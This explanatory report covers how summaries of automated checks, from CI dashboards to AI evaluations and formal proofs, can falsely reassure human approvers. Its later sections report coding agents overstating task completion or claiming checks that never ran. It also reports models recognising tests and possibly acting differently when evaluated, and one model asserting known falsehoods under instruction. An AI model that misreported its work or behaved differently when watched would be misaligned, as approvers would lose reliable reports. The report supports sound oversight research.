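# Summarizing Automated Safety Checks for Human Approval Without False Reassurance

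## What an approver sees, and how approval fails

Automated checks are tests, scans, evaluations or proofs that return a result about a system. Software companies run them before releasing a new version, hospitals run image-analysis programs over X-rays, and AI developers run evaluations before opening a model to the public. In many of these settings, a person called the approver must say yes before anything goes ahead. The approver usually reads a summary of the check results, often a few lines long and sometimes only a green mark. This arrangement assumes that the approver would notice if something were wrong. Whether that is true depends partly on the checks, and largely on what the summary includes and whether anyone looks at it.

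### From system to decision

Each step between the system and the approver's decision loses information. A check tests only one part of the system under particular conditions, and its result reduces what happened to a word such as "passed". The summary reduces all the results to a line or a colour, and the approver turns that into a yes or a no.

For example, an online shop's developers might have 400 automated checks for a new release of its software. The night before the release, 391 run and pass, 6 never run, and 3 fail and then pass on a rerun. The approver sees only the line "All checks passed."

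| Checks | What happened | What the approver may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 391 | Ran once and passed | These checks found no fault in that run |
| 6 | Never ran | Nothing |
| 3 | Failed, then passed on a rerun | Either the shop has a fault that comes and goes, or the check itself is unreliable |

That line can appear without anyone lying. On GitHub, a platform where many teams store and review code, a skipped job reports "Success" and does not block a change, even if the team has made the check compulsory, according to GitHub's *Status checks*. A finished check can end in eight ways, and GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* lists three of them (success, skipped and neutral) as successful. The three reruns can also go unseen, because GitHub's programming interface returns only the latest attempt of each check by default. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, therefore had to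 request every attempt when auditing twelve weeks of approvals at a financial-technology startup. The audit also found a script that had recorded failed checks as passing.

Each of these is a design choice. CircleCI's *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* explains that the company, which runs such checks for its customers, had planned to report skipped jobs as "success" but dropped the plan so that required checks would have to run. On GitHub, if a filter skips a whole workflow (a bundle of jobs), its checks stay "Pending" and block the change, but a single job skipped by a condition counts as a success. So the six missing checks could have stopped the release or been counted as successes in the green line, depending on how somebody had configured the skip.

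Some condensing is still unavoidable, and a person or a program has to do the selecting. An approver who gave each of the 400 results one minute would need six hours and forty minutes. Manji's company, with an engineering team of three, merged 344 changes into its shared code in under three weeks. The problem is worse in large organisations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes codebases where neither the reviewer nor the coding agent (an AI program that writes and alters code) inspects the whole system, and where the tests are too slow to run in full on every change.

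A selective summary can still give the approver access to the evidence. For software that reads figures from financial documents, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a compact packet containing the figure, its place on the page, a confidence level and the result of any consistency check, with the original image still available to inspect. With only "All checks passed", the approver has no indication that there is underlying evidence to inspect.

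### The vocabulary of failure

False reassurance occurs when someone reads a result and becomes more confident than it justifies. The shop's approver believes that 400 checks ran without trouble, but the record supports this for only 391. Even 400 clean passes would leave some residual risk, the chance that a serious fault remains, because no set of checks covers every fault that matters. The feeling of having checked can also give people false reassurance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing defects that raised no alarm.

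Rubber-stamping is approving without an examination that could have led to refusal. The shop's approver rubber-stamps if they would have clicked approve whatever the line contained. The release may still be sound, since the term describes how the decision was made, not whether it was right. An approver can also rubber-stamp without being falsely reassured, if they know the green line means little and sign anyway.

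For a review to be one that "could have led to refusal", the approver needs the power to refuse as well as attention. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories of support. Its advisers had formal authority to override the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for EU institutions, describes this case and distinguishes "meaningful" oversight from a symbolic gesture. UK law draws a similar distinction. *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, requires active involvement and quotes a new statutory provision under which a decision without meaningful human involvement counts as solely automated, so a rubber-stamped decision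 may be treated in law as if no person had been involved.

Automation bias is giving a machine's output too much weight relative to other available information. Suppose a colleague in customer support wrote that morning that refunds were hanging on the test site. The approver has both this message and the green line, but relies only on the line. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. In this case, one of the six checks that never ran covered refunds, so no alarm appeared and the approver did not look. A commission error is following machine advice that is wrong. If the release tool had attributed the three failures to a slow network and recommended going ahead, but the logs showed a real fault in the checkout, an approver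 who followed the recommendation would have made a commission error. The two kinds are harder to tell apart when the machine gives only an all-clear, because the approver sees no warnings and is also encouraged to proceed.

Over-reliance and under-reliance describe two outcomes, accepting machine output when it is wrong and rejecting it when it is right. The approver who releases the shop with broken refunds is over-relying on the checks. The same approver would be under-relying on them if, the following week, all 400 checks ran and passed at the first attempt, no fault existed, and wariness after the refund failure led the approver to delay the release for three days of manual testing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause under-reliance, and that trust should be judged by whether it is in proportion to the aid's actual reliability. Checks that fail at random and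 then pass on a rerun produce such false alarms. A remedy that only makes approvers more suspicious can therefore replace over-reliance with under-reliance, so a fair trial has to count both. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* separately counts machine errors that reviewers corrected, machine errors they accepted, correct outputs they needlessly changed, and unclear cases they passed on.

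### A misleading summary and an unread one

An approver can approve the faulty shop release in two ways. The approver may read every word on the screen but be misled, because "All checks passed" hides nine checks worth asking about. Or the screen may show "391 passed, 6 did not run, 3 passed only on a second attempt", and the approver clicks without reading it.

Both failures cause the same harm, but their remedies have almost nothing in common. Careful readers have already done everything the screen allowed, so training, warnings and extra time do little for them, and the summary has to change. If approvers aren't reading, a better-worded summary won't help, and their working conditions have to change, for example by cutting the number of approvals or requiring a judgment before the machine's verdict appears. ICO's *Human review* includes a guide for auditors that lists two similar reasons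 human review stops being meaningful: automation bias and reviewers' inability to interpret what the system gives them.

Organisations easily blame an approver's inattention when the real problem was a misleading summary. Jarmak points out that a reviewer can look ineffective because the interface concealed the evidence needed for judgment, and investigators who find an approver's name on a bad release will be tempted to look no further. An organisation can check for this by giving the same summary to a competent person with plenty of time and asking what state the release is in. If the answer is wrong, the summary is at fault. If the answer is right but approvers in daily work still let such releases through, the problem is how they read the summary or what happens to people who refuse.

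Fixing one of these problems can also make the other worse. Adding detail can make a summary less misleading, but reading it takes more of the approver's limited attention. For example, few people will read a list of 400 results, even though it leaves nothing out.

### How to recognise rubber-stamping

An approval rate by itself proves little about whether an approver is checking the results, though it is usually what first raises suspicion. If one release in fifty has a serious fault that the results reveal, a perfect approver approves 98% of releases and one who never looks approves 100%, a difference of about one refusal in a year of weekly releases. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, reported a similarly ambiguous rate, with police officers following the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS observes that this may reflect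 trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers were exercising their own judgment.

*Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses Utah court records to examine about 33,500 applications for search warrants, which a judge must approve before the police may search. Judges eventually approved 98% of the applications that officers did not withdraw. The researchers concede that this could mean officers rarely submit weak applications, and they had no independent measure of how many deserved refusal. They also treat the refusals as a sign of some real scrutiny.

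The system also logged when a judge opened each application and when the judge decided. The median time was about three minutes, and one application in ten took a minute or less. Given the length of each document, even a judge reading at 650 words a minute, far above the usual rate of about 240, would not have had time to read a substantial share of the approved applications in full. The logged time also includes filling in the warrant, so it overstates the time available for reading. Judges may reasonably skip standard wording, but the results changed little when the researchers removed it, along with near-duplicate applications.

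The Utah Judiciary rejects the conclusion. It told KSL NewsRadio that the underlying data contained inaccuracies and that its own figures show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026). That average conflicts less with de Figueiredo and colleagues' median than it seems to, because a few very long reviews can raise an average without changing the median. The average in their data was about nine minutes, even after they removed 17 extreme cases. An average of 12 minutes is therefore compatible with many one-minute approvals. The claim that the data contained inaccuracies is harder to settle from outside.

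If an approver decides in less time than reading takes, they did not read everything. A long decision time doesn't show that they did, because they may have just left the page open. Timing is also useful only when there is a lot to read. A one-line summary such as "All checks passed" removes this evidence, because anyone can read it in a second, and a quick click from the shop's approver doesn't show whether they read it.

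A more direct test is to plant known faults in the review stream and see whether approvers catch them. X-ray baggage screening already uses a version of this, in which software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments. What the test measures depends on where the fault is planted. If the shop's managers plant a release whose summary reads "40 checks failed" and the approver passes it, the approver was not reading. If they break the refund page and the summary still comes out green, they have tested the checks and the summary but not the approver. The difficulty of the fault also matters, because a careful approver can miss a subtle one.

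*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) adds an indicator that does not require planted errors, which is to compare how often people override a machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong. Given enough cases, an approver who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. If a machine errs independently in 5% of cases and an approver accepts 200 outputs in a row, the chance that all 200 were correct is below 1 in 28,000. For ten outputs the chance is about 60%, so accepting all ten does not show that the approver failed to review them.

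All these measures assume that a person made the decision. At Manji's company, all 263 merges into the main code from 3 October 2026 onward, excluding routine bot updates, had an approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 of them, the only such approval came from a coding agent using the technical lead's account. For some of the agent-submitted approvals, the lead had made the decision and the agent passed it on. For others, the lead had left the decision to the agents. No record distinguishes the two kinds.

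### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematics and the theory of testing can establish what a pass proves under stated assumptions, regardless of who reads the result. Controlled experiments are the best way to find out whether a particular display changes which problems people catch, because the experimenter knows the right answers and assigns the displays at random. Their weakness is a lack of realism. Many last only about an hour, while habits form over months, and use volunteers who lose nothing by a wrong approval.

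Logs from hospitals and software companies record those habits at full scale. They seldom include the right answers, so a high acceptance rate is as ambiguous as the Utah figure unless someone has planted faults or traced what happened afterwards. Surveys and interviews add reasons that logs don't contain, such as pressure or boredom, though people are poor at reporting their own inattention. Accident inquiries can reconstruct exactly what a decision-maker was shown and what was omitted, but because they start from disasters, they cannot show how often an equally poor summary did no harm.

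## What a passed check proves

A passed check makes a serious fault less likely but seldom rules one out. The remaining risk depends on how likely such a fault was before the check, how often the check catches one, and how often it raises a false alarm. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these figures to give the remaining risk.

### From a pass to a probability

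Suppose that 5% of a company's releases contain a serious fault. A check catches 80% of these faults, but it also raises a false alarm on 10% of sound releases. The easiest way to apply Bayes' rule is to count what would happen to 1,000 releases:

1. Fifty releases are faulty. The check catches 40 of them and passes the other 10.
2. The other 950 are sound. The check wrongly alarms on 95 and passes 855.
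3. In total 865 releases pass, and 10 of those are faulty. The residual risk after a pass is 10 ÷ 865, or about 1.2%.

If the check never ran, the approver has learned nothing and the risk is still 5%. A display that counts skipped checks as passed hides a fourfold difference in risk.

The fault rate before the check matters as much as the check. If the team had just rewritten its payment system and 20% of such releases were faulty, a release that passed the same check would still have a 5.3% chance of being faulty, slightly higher than that of an unchecked ordinary release.

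The calculation is quicker with odds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this form for tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful behaviour from an AI model:

odds of a fault after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a check result is the chance of getting that result from a faulty release divided by the chance of getting it from a sound one. For a pass, it is 0.20 ÷ 0.90, or 0.22. Multiplying the starting odds of a fault, 5 to 95 or 0.053, by this ratio gives odds of 0.012 after a pass, which is again a risk of about 1.2%. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, as with a pass from a check that passes everything.

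When a check fails and then passes on a rerun, the failure multiplies the odds by 0.80 ÷ 0.10, or 8, and the pass multiplies them by 0.22. If the two runs err independently, the risk ends up at 8.6%, higher than if the check had never run. A check that often fails at random has a higher false-alarm rate, so its failures deserve less weight, but an approver who sees only the final pass cannot make that adjustment.

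### Why counting ticks misleads

Suppose a release passes five checks of this quality. If their errors are independent, so that one check missing a fault makes the others no more likely to miss it, each pass multiplies the odds by 0.22. The residual risk falls to about 0.003%, or one release in 35,000. But the five checks might always give the same answer, for example because they all use the same faulty test data. Then the other four passes add no information after the first, and the risk is still 1.2%. The approver sees five ticks in both cases, although the risks differ by a factor of about 400.

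| What happened | Residual risk |
|---|---|
| The check never ran | 5% |
| One check passed | 1.2% |
| One check failed, then passed on an independent rerun | 8.6% |
| Five independent checks passed | 0.003% |
| Five checks that always agree passed | 1.2% |

Real checks usually fall somewhere between independence and perfect agreement. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured where for a panel of AI judges, which are language models that grade text or other models' output. The study gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, *r*, into an effective number of independent judges: *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of judges. With nine judges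 and a correlation of 0.391, the effective number is 2.18.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some answers counted as errors may be defensible readings. Still, the effective number of independent judges was also about two on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

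Varied judges can still make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that a panel of ten judges was equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, and also between models that were individually more accurate. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore improve each judge's accuracy but also increase the share of errors they have in common.

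Engineers face the same problem with backup components. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) considers a system that fails only if all its components fail. If engineers can't rule out the components failing together, testing each one separately supports no stronger guarantee than testing the whole system. Similarly, the evidence from two passed checks can be combined only if someone knows how the checks are related, which a count of passed checks doesn't show.

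### The rule of three

Some checks consist of many trials of the same kind, such as 300 test purchases in an online shop. If all 300 succeed, the observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If each trial has a failure chance of *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons whose patients had not yet suffered a particular complication, provided there were more than 30 patients.

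If 300 test purchases all succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A shop with 100,000 purchases a day could pass this test and still have 1,000 failures a day. The bound means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would complete 300 purchases without a failure at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on how likely such failure rates were before the test.

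The number of trials needed to rule out rare failures soon becomes impractical. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. Kaur finds that a clean result on a public benchmark of 520 harmful prompts is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it is only weak evidence for the lower rate. A clean result is much more useful for ruling out higher rates. Kaur calculates that a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts without a failure.

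A pass mark of "no failures" can also make nearly identical systems look different. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes an exam for robot skills that allows no safety aborts in 100 attempts. A skill with a true abort rate of 1% passes 37% of the time. When a skill for placing a phone on its stand was developed twice, one version passed with no aborts and the other failed with one, although the plausible ranges for their abort rates overlapped almost entirely.

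A summary can easily include an upper bound. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports one test result as 0 events in 20 with an upper limit of 13.9%, next to the 20% rate its designers had decided in advance to tolerate. A reader can see from these figures that the system passed and how close the upper limit came to the tolerated rate, neither of which is clear from "0% failures" alone.

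### Whether the trials resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of situations as real use. Three hundred runs of one purchase with the same card and the same product are closer to a single trial. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) points out that successive decisions by a car's software may depend on one another, so independence is at best approximate. Simulated trials add another uncertainty, because the simulator may differ from the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that testers should include this uncertainty in their estimate of residual risk, and decide when to stop testing based on the risk they are willing to accept.

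The assumption also fails if the tested system can tell that it is being tested, as many language models can. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model for misalignment (a tendency to act against its developers' intentions) because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its tests unreliable.

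Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, which shows that recognition can change behaviour. Knecht and colleagues found that models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. An approver therefore can't assume that a test is worthless because the model recognised it, but needs to know whether anyone checked if recognition changed the model's behaviour.

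Suppose a faulty model always detects the test and then behaves exactly like a sound one. Both pass 90% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and, by Bayes' rule, the residual risk after a pass is still 5%. If the faulty model detects the test half the time, the risk is 3.1%. More tests may not help, since all the passes can have a common cause in the model detecting that it is being tested. Kaur shows formally that if a model adopts a single strategy once it detects testing, that strategy limits the evidence that all the tests together can provide.

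### Averages and coverage

An accurate average success rate can still hide the most important failures. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, twelve attempts to develop a robot skill reached a success rate of at least 95%, but five of them failed the exam because each had between one and four safety aborts in 100 episodes. In a later test on 300 new layouts, four borderline skills all succeeded 96–97% of the time, but their abort rates ranged from essentially zero to 3–4%. A summary containing only the success rate would have made the four look about equally safe. Summaries need to report severe failures separately, with their own count and upper bound.

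Coverage, the share of relevant faults or situations that the checks could have revealed, is harder to report because nobody can count all of those faults or situations exactly. It also limits how far passed checks can reduce the residual risk. If 5% of releases have a serious fault, and one in ten of those faults is of a kind that no check could reveal, about 0.5% of releases contain an undetectable fault. These releases pass as easily as sound ones, so the residual risk cannot fall below about 0.5%, however many checks pass.

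When software teams report "code coverage", they usually mean the share of program lines that ran during the tests. A test can run the line that calculates a refund without checking that the amount is correct, so tests with 100% code coverage can still miss most faults.

Even the simpler denominator, the number of trials, is often missing or hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits zero or near-zero results in AI developers' published reports. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task, Anthropic's from different tasks with 30 attempts at each, and Google's from tasks with 5 to 30 attempts each, depending on difficulty. These zeros cannot be meaningfully compared. The audit selected documents because they contained such results, so it cannot show how common poor reporting is. It does show that a bare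 "0%" may not mean a count of exactly zero, since the writer may have rounded.

### What a formal proof establishes

A formal proof doesn't generalise from a sample, so the rule of three doesn't apply. Someone writes a precise statement in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker verifies every step of the argument for it. The result covers every case the statement describes, including those no tester would think of, but it establishes only the formal statement.

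One of the central theorems about lean-zip, a data-compression library written in Lean, is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which an AI agent ran the program on more than 105 million inputs designed to break it. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find a crash in the part that opens archive files, which no proof covered, and a memory error in the underlying software that every Lean program relies on. The theorem also doesn't establish that the program makes data smaller, since a program that returned all data unchanged would satisfy it too.

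The approver therefore needs to judge the statement instead of the proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) documents what can happen if nobody does this well. AI coding agents wrote an implementation of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, together with formal specifications of what the code should do. One specification set the number of message bits in each coefficient to two, which is correct only for the smallest version of FrodoKEM. The code matched the specification, so every proof succeeded, and the ordinary tests passed for the smallest version. Only tests that compared the larger versions with known correct answers revealed the error. Tests are a weaker kind of check than proof, but these caught the error because their expected answers came from outside the specification.

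Mismatches between a formal statement and the intended problem are common enough to plan for. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical problems maintained by Google DeepMind, has corrected 291 such statements. An audit of 100 statements found 14 unfaithful ones. Only three were weaker than intended, so that a proof could establish too little. Most of the others kept the problem's difficulty or were impossible to prove, which wastes effort but doesn't falsely reassure anyone.

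The mistake is often small. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of problems written for Lean, a widely used proof checker. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, so an ordinary-looking subtraction can change what a theorem means. Some statements began with contradictory conditions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepts a proof of such a statement whatever its conclusion.

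Finding these errors takes someone who knows what the statement was for. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026), experts examined AI solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Only 13 of the 63 technically correct solutions addressed the problem as intended. The proofs were in ordinary language, but the researchers note that formal verification would not have helped, because the difficulty lay in what the question meant.

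The work is still much smaller than checking a long proof by hand, and people can do it in advance. *Formal Conjectures* already had a reviewed statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, before OpenAI solved it. OpenAI's formal proof used that statement with only technical adaptations, so nobody could suspect OpenAI of choosing a convenient version. The project also has a person inspect the statement again whenever a proof of an open problem arrives.

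An approver also needs to know that the proof checker ran. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) examines an encryption library made by Cryspen. The two companies were in a public dispute. For one component, Cryspen's status table contained "yes" in all three columns, including correctness, but the standard build accepted the component's proofs without checking them. One of the unchecked statements, that 12-bit numbers always fit in a single bit, was false. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) responded on Cryspen's behalf to earlier criticism from Symbolic Software, writing that Cryspen explains to customers what it verifies and against which specification, and that it had begun revising its documentation to make this clearer.

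Proof checkers can contain faults too. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes one in Lean, which Lean's developers fixed within days. A summary should therefore name the version of the checker used.

### The facts a summary must carry

To work out the residual risk, the reader of a summary needs:

- what each check looks for, and whether it passed at once, passed only on a rerun or never ran
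- how often comparable releases have had serious faults
- each check's catch rate and false-alarm rate, and where these estimates come from
- which checks share test data, tools or AI models, and could therefore miss the same fault
- for repeated trials, the number of trials and failures, how the testers chose them, what counted as a failure and whether the system could recognise a test
- severe failures, separately from any average
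- known kinds of serious fault that no check could have revealed
- for a proof, the statement in plain words, its assumptions, and who compared it with the intention

Most of this changes little between releases, so a team can write it down once and link to it from the daily summary. The summary then needs to show only the results and anything that has changed.

The catch rate is usually the hardest figure to obtain. Teams can estimate it by planting known faults and counting how many the check finds. *MutDafny* (2025) applies this idea to formal specifications by making small changes to a program and testing whether it still passes verification. If a change affects what the program does and the program still passes, the specification may be too weak. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so the estimate can be too high.

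Even a rough estimate of the check's catch rate is useful. If the team knows only that the check catches between 50% and 90% of serious faults, the residual risk after a pass is between 0.6% and 2.8%, using the other figures from the first example. An approver can weigh that range against the harm a faulty release would do and decide whether to ask for another check.

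## What is lost when machines write the summary

Even if a team records every fact an approver needs, a program or language model may drop some when it summarizes the records. Researchers measure this loss by comparing each statement in a summary with its source. A program that counts skipped checks as passed will make that mistake for every release until someone fixes the rule. A language model's errors are harder to correct because it writes new sentences for each summary, so the errors vary.

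### Five common losses

- A check that never ran appears as passed. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases. The file it delivered differed from every version it had run.
- Reruns disappear, as the online shop's three did in "All checks passed".
- Caveats disappear. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, give the example of a diabetes trial. Two weekly doses of a drug had controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. A model's summary called the drug effective and safe for this group, without the doses, the 26 weeks or the placebo.
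- The scope widens. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that tested a plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test took 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. It hung on the user's next attempt.
- An average hides severe failures, as with the robot skills whose similar success rates concealed different rates of safety aborts.

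### Broader claims in scientific summaries

To measure dropped caveats, Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries by ten language models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. They looked for three changes: a result about the people studied restated as a claim about a whole group, a past-tense finding put in the present tense, and a finding turned into a recommendation.

Experts had already summarized the 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a medical digest. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. In the larger test on abstracts, the three Claude models did not generalize significantly more than the originals, whereas six of the other seven models did.

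Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies made broad generalizations more likely overall, with odds 1.9 times those for a plain request. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad generalization. Among DeepSeek's summaries of all 100 abstracts, 46 did after a plain request and 87 did after the request for accuracy, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell from 31 to 24. A team that adds "be accurate" to its instructions therefore needs to test whether the wording helps with its own model. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, had a clearer benefit. The odds of a broad generalization were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

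These models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The audit also counted changes of wording, and a change to the present tense is sometimes justified. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which compared how laypeople, scientists and models interpret broad claims, suggests that models overuse such claims because they overestimate their credibility, but it did not measure summaries again. The same change of wording is easy to make when summarizing checks. When "The refund test passed on Tuesday's version" becomes "refunds work", the reader no longer knows to ask about Wednesday's version.

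### Coding agents' reports of their own work

A coding agent usually ends a task by reporting its changes and the checks it ran. Researchers have audited these reports in several ways. Yang and colleagues compared them with logs of the agents' actions. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 work sessions for developers' objections. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the descriptions of pull requests, which are changes submitted for review, with the changes themselves. The rates differ widely because each audit counts something different.

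| Audit | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one claim that the agent's records contradict or do not support | 162 of 435 (37%) |
| Tang and colleagues | Developers' objections that involved an inaccurate report | 23% of 16,118 |
| Gong and colleagues | Pull-request descriptions that clearly do not match the change | 406 of 23,247 (1.7%) |
| *AgentSWE*, editing tasks | Runs in which the delivered agent made a claim that its records contradict | 13 of 33 (39%) |

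The 37% figure is the most useful one for an approver because it comes from a random sample of sessions. One researcher checked every claim against the preceding conversation and commands, and a second verified the labels. They labeled a claim unfaithful only if there was evidence against it or it went beyond what the records established, not merely because it was untested. Of the 162 affected reports, 100 contained more than one unfaithful claim. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so rates inside companies may differ.

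Tang and colleagues' figure excludes false reports that no developer noticed. A language model extracted candidate objections, a second pass discarded almost half of them as unsupported, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the rest to be genuine. Objections to inaccurate reports made up a growing share of all objections from September 2024 to April 2026, but objections as a whole became rarer, so the growing share doesn't show that false reports became more common.

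Gong and colleagues' rate is so low largely because they used an automatic score. It compares the length of the description with the size of the change, looks for the types of file the description mentions, and checks whether the wording suits the type of task. It cannot detect whether a test ran. In a hand-labelled sample, it found only 55% of the mismatched descriptions, and about a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers also classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand, and the most common fault, at 45%, was claiming a change that had not been made. Reviewers accepted 28% of the pull requests the score flagged and 80% of the others, so many of the crudest mismatches probably did not pass review.

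Agents seldom invent test results. Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Only 21 (6%) misreported the outcome of a check, while 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its change to the wrong place. Another reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" because a health check had passed, but the check had examined the previous version. Users may notice a broken feature more easily than a misquoted test result, so the true proportions could differ.

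*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) offers similar evidence. Its experiments with four coding agents confirmed 13 over-claims. Yet the researcher could trace the commands of two of the agents, and these had run the tests before their final message in all 288 steps. An approver who asks only "did you run the tests?" may get a truthful yes and still be misled about whether the feature works.

In the other *AgentSWE* tasks, where the audit covered the building agent's own report, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. A report of failure therefore deserves more trust than a report of success, and an approver with little time should spend it checking claims of success.

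An agent's report can be wrong without the agent having meant to mislead. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception, treats a claim that a check ran or passed as knowingly unsupported if the agent's log shows that the check never ran. If a report accurately says that the visible tests passed, a later failure in a hidden test does not make it dishonest. Either kind of report can falsely reassure an approver, but the remedy for an honest, narrow report is to state its limits more prominently.

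AI developers report progress on their own measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the underlying model as less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. It also describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows are false when it judges the harm to be low. Anthropic wrote that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, was much less inclined than any predecessor to leave flaws in code unreported. The vendor blog Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 (2026), reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for that model, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. These figures are second-hand, and they can't be compared with the 37% from ordinary sessions unless the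 two tests used similar tasks and definitions.

*Truthgate* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on programming tasks in which the tests could not all pass. The model hid no failures in 36 runs, so the 95% upper bound on its concealment rate is about 8%. The instructions did affect whether it called a task done. When they included the sentence "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", it reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that sentence, it declared the task done in 4 of 12 runs, though its reports still disclosed the failing tests. A summary that kept only the word "done" would have left out those failures.

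### When a model relies on a tool's all-clear

A model that summarizes checks must also interpret other tools' results, and it may pass on a wrong all-clear. *Trusting the Tool*, published in October 2026, measured this with static analysis, which examines code without running it. The study used 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each made up of a function with a known security flaw and its repaired version. Language models judged whether each function was vulnerable, in some cases with an analyser's notes beside the code.

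Some of the notes were deliberately false. A false assurance stated that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm stated that a safety check in the repaired code was missing or gave no protection. A careful reader of the function could refute either. The study compared each false note's effect with that of true notes about the same operations, in 16,572 audits by eleven model configurations.

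False assurances lowered accuracy more than false alarms did. The model deepseek-chat detected 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances. Four of the seven other models tested to confirm the pattern lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the eleven models. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because an alarm directed it to the relevant line, where it found the safety check.

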